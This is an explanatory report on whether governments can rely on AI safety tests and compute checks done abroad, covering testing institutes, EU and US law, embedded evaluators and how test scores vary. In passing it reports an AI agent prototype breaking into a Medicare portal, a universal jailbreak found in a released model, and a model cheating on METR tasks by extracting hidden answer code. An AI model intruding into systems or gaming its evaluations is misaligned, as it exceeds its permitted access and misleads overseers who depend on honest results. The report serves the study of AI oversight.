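# Relying on AI safety tests and compute checks carried out in other countries

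## What does it mean to rely on a check done in another country?

Governments often rely on inspections that others carried out abroad. A medicines regulator may accept a foreign agency's report on a factory, and an aviation authority may accept another country's certificate for an aircraft. This practice is now under discussion for artificial intelligence (AI), because a few countries host the companies and data centres behind the most capable models, while people nearly everywhere use those models.

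Suppose a company trains a model in state A and hires a private firm, also in A, to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The firm reports that the model passed, and the company starts selling access in state B. Officials in B can type questions into the model like any other customer, but they can't enter the data centre or examine the model itself. B is the relying state, meaning it uses the result of a check it did not carry out. The check took place in A, the host state. The firm is a testing body, which here means any organisation, public or private, that tests or inspects and reports the result. It carried out a safety test, which is a structured trial of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards.

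Australia was in B's position for much of 2026. In June an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software) run by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into a Medicare data portal. The government learned of this in September from an OpenAI email. Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that an OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. In November the government announced that it would require independent evaluation of the most capable models. A parliamentary committee then suggested that companies training their models offshore could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed testing bodies in several countries. The committee's recommendations do not change the law, as the law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Australia's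 AI Inquiry* (2026), but if parliament adopted this one, Australia would rely at least partly on testers who answer to other governments.

### Why the relying state can't simply look

B's inspectors have no right to enter A. B can make access a condition of selling to its citizens, and a company may agree, but A's government can still block it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not supply its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Washington reversed the policy in October. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models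 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has the best-funded government body that regularly tests AI models, so a country with less to offer can hardly expect more secure access.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. The most valuable thing in the data centre is the model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the developer has commercial reasons to keep visitors away from them, and its government may have military ones. Testing can also reveal secrets. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that when foreign employees of American developers test what a model knows about chemical or nuclear weapons, the test could release export-controlled information to them. The same could happen with a foreign inspector, and a more thorough inspection might release more of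 that information.

Qualified testers are also in short supply. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that when Australia announced its plans, the country's professional body for technology workers asked where the qualified testers would come from.

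From outside, B can use satellite images and intelligence work to get a rough picture of a country's investment in computing and electricity, but these do not reliably show what the chips are calculating. For that reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider one-sided observation of limited use here in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

Countries can run safety tests on some foreign models themselves. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough money and hardware can download the models and test them at home without permission. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in The National Law Review, reports that the American government's testing centre did this in 2026 with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Testing a downloaded model still does not reveal what else the developer trained, or what its data centre was used for last month.

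### Two claims that need separate evidence

B may want to confirm that the model passed a safety test, or that A's computers did what their operators declared. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one may not support the other.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure it in chips and time, or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetical operation on numbers with a decimal point. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 operations a second will perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. A data centre is the building that houses the chips and supplies their power and cooling. The computing claim might be an operator's declaration that its chips spent those ninety days training one named model. B might want to check this, perhaps because an agreement limits the size of training runs or requires a test for every model above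 a certain size.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take the problem apart in a way that shows how the claims fit together. They consider a rule that covers all large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. To confirm that a country keeps such a rule, an outsider has to establish that:

- the declared work really happened as declared;
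- the declared models have the properties that the rule requires;
- the known data centres did no large undeclared work on the side;
- no large undeclared data centres exist.

A safety test is relevant only to the second item, since the others are about computers. Even if the model on sale passes every test, B learns nothing about a second model trained in the same building. B also couldn't tell from a perfect record of every operation whether the finished model can design a pathogen. The claims are still connected, because unless the first item holds, B can't be sure that the tested model is the one that came out of the declared training run.

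Neither claim is easy to confirm at present. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. It expects more from checks on hardware, because chips are physical, countable and concentrated in few hands. Harack and colleagues nonetheless judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today, and could be only after about five years of serious effort. A developer can also rent capacity in a third country, as the UN board notes, and a check confined to A would miss it.

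### Who does the checking, and what B has to believe

Verification means gathering evidence on whether another party follows a rule or tells the truth about what it did. A country that can't do this itself can get the result from a foreign authority, a private testing body, or a joint or international team.

A foreign authority may have legal powers and security clearances that no visitor will ever get, but it also takes orders from a government with its own interest in the result. Private testers can be quicker and more specialised, but they depend on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public, that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. A joint team includes some of B's own people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About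 AI Development* (2025) sketches a modest version in which international inspectors watch the main researchers run their tests. The weakness of joint teams is political, since the states have to agree on who goes in and what they may see. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

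Whichever source B uses, it has to believe five things in a row.

A check done in another country is meaningful only if someone has defined what counts as passing, and most governments haven't. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions have converged on requiring tests but have mostly left open what passing one would mean. A pass in one country may therefore correspond to nothing in another country's law. Even a precise definition can miss its purpose, because a low score on a particular set of questions may be a poor proxy for safety.

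Next comes the inspector, who must be competent enough to find a problem and free enough to report it.

Relying on a check also means relying on the equipment used. In a safety test, this is the hardware and software that deliver the questions and record the answers. In a check on computing, it might be a power meter or a device that reads traffic between chips. Some chips offer a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. Britain's institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the present versions, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the feature would withstand every attack a state could mount.

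The fourth link is the model examined, which must be the same one that B's users get. Access that would let an inspector confirm this would also help a thief steal the model.

The report comes last, and B may receive it as a summary with the sensitive parts removed. Its conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

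The more links this chain has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If B gives each link a 95 percent chance of holding, and the links fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. This calculation suits accidents, but someone trying to deceive B will look for the weakest link and target it. Baker and colleagues apply this logic to their four-part scheme, where the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest part. B therefore gains little by spending more on an already excellent inspector if nobody has confirmed which model was on the machine.

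### Error, leniency and deception

A wrong result can come from an honest mistake, a tester who goes easy on a paying client, or a host government that wants B to believe something false. A safeguard against one of these may not work against another.

Honest error is the easiest problem to address. Testers might phrase their questions badly and so underestimate the model, or they might misread a log. Nobody is hiding anything, so a second competent team with access to the first team's notes has a fair chance of finding the fault. Training and published methods also help, as does accreditation, which is a formal finding by an outside body that a testing body is competent and impartial for stated tasks. However, two teams using the same flawed test will agree with each other.

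Commercial leniency looks similar from B's side but has a different cause. The tester already knows how to do the job, so more training won't help. It also knows who pays and who will choose the tester next time. Without lying, it can leave out an awkward trial or soften a sentence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms that stop developers shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also call for waiting periods when staff move between auditors and the industry, and for a supervisory body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. A repeat test helps here too, provided the developer neither pays for it nor picks who does it.

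Most of these remedies fail if the host state itself is trying to deceive. A government that wants to hide a military training run can instruct the company, coach the staff and have its own accreditation agency vouch for the tester. Credentials issued in A then give B little assurance, however well they guard against ordinary sloppiness. B needs evidence that A could not easily fake, from instruments that both sides have taken apart and examined, B's own people on the site, whistleblowers or intelligence. Ruling out deception is an unsolved problem even when only a company is being audited. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

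If a data centre in A breaks a rule, it can be hard to tell whether the company acted alone or with official backing. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations. A host government should notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so its silence could be a sign of complicity. That inference seems weak on its own, since the government may simply not have noticed. Australia, which nobody suspects of complicity, failed for three months to notice an intrusion into its own health portal.

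### How far to rely

B can usually choose how far to rely on the result. At most, it can accept the result as if it had done the check itself, which regulators call recognition, or mutual recognition when both sides do it. This suits cases where the testing body has a track record, the stakes are moderate and the host state has no evident motive to cheat.

B can also accept the result and keep the right to back-check, that is, to have someone else repeat part of the inspection to see whether the first report was true. Even a modest sample is likely to reveal frequent errors. If a testing body gets one result in ten wrong, and B repeats twenty chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong result is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). For a safety test, B might put some of the same questions to the public version of the model, although that version may refuse questions that the original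 testers could ask with the safeguards switched off. Claims about computing are harder to back-check, because B can't rerun even part of a training run without the developer's data and code and many chips of its own.

A more cautious country B would treat the foreign result as one input, consider it alongside its own trials, incident reports and whatever its intelligence services know, and decide for itself. For high-stakes claims, most private audits today probably don't justify more reliance than this. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says.

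Finally, B can disregard the result. It must then run its own test, keep the model out, or let it in without assurance. B can make different choices for different claims, so it might accept A's safety test with back-checks but refuse A's account of how its data centres were used. Keeping a model out also protects B less than it seems to. A ban on sales does little to stop people from using weights that anyone can download. It also would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal. The agent was a prototype still in training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), and it reached the Australian website without anyone in Australia having bought it.

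## Which AI safety tests by outsiders do governments accept today?

No known law gives a foreign AI safety test automatic effect, so a developer whose model passed in one country can't use the report to claim the right to sell it in another. Outsiders test many of the leading models, but mostly because the developers allow it, and governments can give the results as much or as little weight as they like. The European Union and two American states have begun to write outside testing into law, but their rules are too new to have much of a track record.

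### Cooperation between government institutes

Britain and the United States agreed to work together on AI safety testing in April 2024, soon after each had set up an AI safety institute. They signed a memorandum of understanding, which normally creates no legal duties. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes intended to run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and to look into exchanging staff. The governments also committed to sharing information about models' capabilities and risks. Neither government promised in the announcement to accept the other's findings in place of its own.

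Britain's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 the American institute reached its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to new models before and after release. The two institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, and called their findings preliminary. Neither institute had the power to block a release.

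Because all of this was voluntary, Britain had no right to test the next model. Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic left out of the institute's pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, though his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

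It is unclear how far this was Anthropic's own decision. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, about three weeks before the White House's request became public. Mint inferred that the company had followed the request. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Anthropic gave no reason, and that the American government had blocked the company earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. According to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, the October reversal allows American developers to give Britain early access but does not require them to.

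The institutes that the Australian committee wanted to rely on belong to a wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, home to several leading developers, is not a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the United Kingdom also became coordinator.

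The Network's members compare methods and run joint exercises, but the Network doesn't license testers or certify models. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes the guidance will make results from different testers easier to compare, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That would help a state that relies on foreign tests, because it can learn little from their scores without knowing how they relate to its own.

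The guidance is narrow, though. *Best Practice* (2026), by NAAIMES (the Network's initials), covers only existing automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers. It excludes tests of safeguards and agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow every step and still have no agreed way to decide whether the model had passed. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

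Nothing in the Network's published accounts of its work obliges members to accept each other's results. Membership doesn't guarantee access to models either, since the United States could belong to the Network and still ask its developers to withhold models from the Network's coordinator. If Australia adopted the committee's suggestion, it would have to decide for itself what an institute's report must contain and what result is good enough.

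### Outside testers in European and American law

Under Article 39 of the European Union's AI Act, a testing body established outside the EU may check products before sale if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. It would then do the same work as a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out these checks. If a product passed, the resulting certificate would help clear it for sale throughout the EU. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission, the EU's executive, to seek mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

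No such agreement is yet known to cover AI. Article 39 also concerns AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as some face-recognition systems. General-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude fall under separate rules, which do not require a certificate from a notified body. Even if a foreign laboratory could one day approve a face-recognition product for the European market, its report on whether a general-purpose model can help design a pathogen would have no formal standing.

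Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to test general-purpose models itself under Article 92. It may do so when the developer's documents don't give it enough information to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access through the interface that software developers use, or request the source code. It may also appoint independent experts, who must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers and be able to work objectively. Someone from outside the EU could meet these criteria, but they would be working for the Commission, and approval from their home government would give them no advantage.

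Developers do not receive a licence for doing well in such an evaluation. If the result is bad, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine developers that break the rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Private testers have a role under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models carry the most serious risks agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. Evaluators need expertise and the ability to keep information secure, and a foreign firm can offer both. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it started looking for evaluators early and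 found nobody qualified. The second exception may apply fairly often while good testers are so scarce.

NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not be an accident of the test's set-up, it must hold outside the test, and another team must be able to reproduce it. A developer could offer the Commission a foreign report that meets these conditions as evidence, but the Commission would still reach its own view.

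In the United States, the states have acted first. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent safety audits from 2028. In California, AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 is also part of the state's effort to regulate outside testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the new California laws as a process for validating auditors. This validation applies to the auditor and does not clear any particular model for sale. Neither state has yet shown in practice how it will treat foreign auditors. A clean audit in Illinois cannot bind another country's government, although that government may find it useful.

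The federal government also tests models, under a voluntary scheme the president ordered in June 2026. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A foreign government that wanted to rely on the reviews would have had trouble finding out what a model had to do to pass. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

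Most other countries have no legal requirement that a foreign test could satisfy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that, as of July 2026, none outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22 percent of the provisions it examined were in binding law, and almost every public body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on its findings. These countries would need to create a requirement before a foreign test could count towards meeting it. The requirement Australia announced in November would be a first step.

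### The promises of September 2026

While legislators were working on these rules, American developers made two overlapping promises. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

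Signatories to the one-page accord agree to set up internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. A favourable report would therefore mean that the company is monitoring its models in the way it said it would, but a model could still have a dangerous ability.

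Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal mechanism for enforcing the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with it using audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications, but a foreign government reading two such reports would still face this problem.

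The administration has since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

Anthropic began embedding evaluators sooner. The first it named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture seems not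 to meet.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, looks like a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio. Anthropic explains that some evidence about its models would help attackers or competitors if it became public, so it shows that evidence to evaluators, who publish as much as they safely can along with their reasoning. A relying state will never see some of that evidence, so this helps only to the extent that the state trusts the evaluators.

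On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, internal monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

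Apollo's terms are the most informative for anyone who has to rely on the results. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Among other things, it will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against the company's intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If material is removed, Apollo can explain how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI refused to attest. A foreign official should probably read these notes about missing evidence before the conclusions.

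Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. A private tester can apparently be foreign, since Apollo began in London. A foreign government can read whatever the assessors publish, but that gives it no say in what they examine. A favourable report also gives the developer no legal advantage in that government's market.

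### Should governments recognise each other's tests?

The practical case for recognition is that it avoids repeated tests. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If each of the Network's ten members had wanted its own test of all three models, the two companies would have had to accommodate thirty tests. Much of that work would have been duplicated, because a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* observes in its review of earlier research. All ten members would also have needed the same few specialists.

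Smaller countries have more to gain, because for a government with no testers of its own, the alternative to an imperfect foreign test is no test at all. Kenya, for instance, could receive a report from a country that had access to a new model before release. This works only if a member of the group has access and is willing to share what it learns. For Mythos 5.1, only American organisations could have supplied the report.

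Duplicate tests have some value. Suppose that any one test has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If ten governments rely on the same test, there is a 20 percent chance that all ten will miss it. Adding a second test whose errors are unrelated to the first would reduce the chance of a miss to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). In practice the improvement would be smaller, since testers often use the same public question sets. Adding a test that uses different methods would therefore do more good than adding another that uses the same ones.

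The methods are also immature. Two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model, partly because they differ in how well they draw out its abilities. NAAIMES warns that doing this poorly can lead to serious misestimates of what a model can do. A recognition agreement signed now might commit governments to tests they would soon want to replace. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, often long before release. Apollo hopes to do more embedded work, so it isn't neutral, but the Medicare intrusion, by a prototype still in training, fits its argument well. Embedded evaluation isn't a settled method either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers its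 proposals as a minimal starting point and cautions that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little attention.

Better testing methods would not resolve disagreements about acceptable risk. Suppose a test finds that a model completes 30 percent of simulated break-ins to computer networks. Two states could accept that figure and still disagree about whether the model should be on sale. State A may tolerate the risk because its networks are well defended and its companies earn money from the model, while State B may not because its hospitals run old software. In guidance summarised by UK AISI, France's evaluation institute recommends first working out which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change that decision. A test designed around State A's decision may not measure what State B needs to know.

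Governments are not close to agreeing on a common threshold. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Bloomberg reported. It therefore seems premature for countries to recognise each other's passes for the most capable models. Sharing measurements requires much less agreement. State B could accept State A's scores, provided that A also discloses how it ran the test and what it left out, and then apply its own threshold. Full disclosure will not always be possible. In the same collection of guidance, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold some details, such as the questions in tests on biological weapons. Publishing those questions could help people misuse the information and would let developers train future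 models on the answers.

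## What can an AI safety test done abroad establish?

A careful safety test can show how one version of a model behaved under certain conditions, but not yet that the model is safe. After about a year of testing, UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify that a model is safe. A state that receives a foreign report therefore has to work out what the tester did and how much of it applies to the model its citizens are using.

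### Was it the model now on sale?

Developers may offer several versions of a model under one name, so the test report has to identify the version tested. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. If someone alters even one of the billions of numbers in a set of model weights, the program will give a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code, so a developer can publish it without revealing them.

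The tester can print the hash in its report. If the weights are public, State B can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare the two. If they are secret, somebody with access to the developer's servers has to make the comparison for B, or the servers have to produce signed records. A signed record lists the files that a machine loaded, the program it ran, the settings and the time. The machine adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. B could then compare records from the test with records from the servers that answer its citizens' questions. The signature shows whose key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but a machine that someone has tampered with can sign a false record.

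B also cannot tell from a hash whether a change to a model is trivial or dangerous. If a developer fine-tunes the model, meaning that it continues the training on a smaller set of examples, the weights and the hash both change, but B learns only that something is different. Some fine-tuning methods keep the changes in a small separate file, so the hash of the original weights still matches even though the model behaves differently. The hash also doesn't cover tools such as web search, or the many safeguards that are separate from the weights, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A useful signed record would cover all of these parts.

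A test of safeguards may not properly cover the version of a model that is released, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for the released version. But UK AISI was unable to properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If OpenAI changed only the filters, the hash of the weights would still have matched, so B could not have used it to check whether the repair worked.

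A report can also go out of date when the developer has changed nothing. UK AISI suggests testing again after outsiders publish new agent software or new ways around safeguards, as well as after a developer adds tools or lets customers fine-tune the model. How people in B use the model also matters. The Singapore AI Safety Institute stresses that tests should fit the setting in which people will use a system. If a hospital in B connected the model to patient records, a foreign test of the model alone would be poor evidence about whether the model would leak those records.

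### How much could the tester see and do?

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of a tester disclosing its access. METR used a software interface to access the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer safeguards (METR, 2026). It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. OpenAI supplied set-up instructions and answers to a questionnaire.

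A test run with a model's safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while a test with them off shows what someone could do after breaking the safeguards or stealing the weights. A country relying on the results may care about both, but it has to know which kind of test was run, because a low score with the safeguards on may mean only that the model refused to answer.

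METR also disclosed that OpenAI had some control over its text, which many readers in B would not have guessed from the results. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR's informal understanding was that they would look only for confidential material, and it didn't change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

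Time also limits what a test can establish. UK AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting, and gave low confidence. Tests with some manual work took one to two weeks. The most thorough tests involved experts trying to misuse the model, and sometimes trials of whether it helped human volunteers, and could last several weeks. The institute planned to move up a tier when a lower tier gave worrying or surprising results. This saves effort, but if the lower tiers miss a dangerous ability, it may never be tested thoroughly, and UK AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how often this would happen.

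B should also ask how hard the tester tried to draw out abilities that the model has but doesn't display by default, which is called elicitation. Testers reword the instructions, give the model software tools, fine-tune it on similar tasks or find ways round its safeguards. UK AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker might.

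Elicitation can also make a score too high. If a tester keeps adjusting its instructions on the questions used for the final score, it may find wording that suits only those questions. NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups. As a rule of thumb, the tester tries out ideas on two to five questions, adjusts its set-up on 70 to 80 percent, and saves the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score, without looking at them beforehand. The tester should also record which settings it tried and abandoned. B can then judge from that record whether the tester put in as much effort as the attackers B is worried about.

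### How far does the score depend on the method?

Before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights are public. The aim was to see whether the institutes would get the same results, so the tests had little to do with danger. But on a set of school maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9 percent, Britain at 94.8 and the United States at 96.4. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams then shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

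On a reading test, the American, British and Singaporean teams got different scores for the same model because of deliberate choices about how to run the test. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill with a limit of 80, the model would have been acceptable in Britain and Singapore but not in the United States.

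In the Network's next exercise, nine members tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, ranging from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. They used about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders found, on average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's.

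Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the pattern varied. Privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest overall. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to jailbreaking prompts only about half the time. South Korea would therefore learn little from an English-language test about the risk of jailbreaking in Korean.

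Even a translated test may not suit the country relying on it. Canadian evaluators judged the Cantonese responses as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and found that some prompts no longer worked as tests of malicious use in that legal and cultural setting.

The institutes also had another AI model grade the responses. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones. In many of these disagreements, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the grading model marked the response as acceptable.

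An exercise published in July 2025 moved on to testing agents. UK AISI led a part on cybersecurity, and the European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the agents couldn't do real damage. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 and 23 percent.

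These failure rates include cases where the agent did no harm. When the request was innocent, an agent also failed if it refused, and in some of these tasks it failed if it couldn't work its tools. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the innocent tasks because they couldn't carry them out. The overall pass rate therefore wouldn't help a finance ministry worried about fraud tell dangerous agents from merely incompetent ones. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with humans in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent, and both were usually more lenient than the humans. Each tested model also did the tasks only once per language, so the figures don't measure how much its behaviour varies between attempts.

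Scoring rules can have a much larger effect than any of this. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

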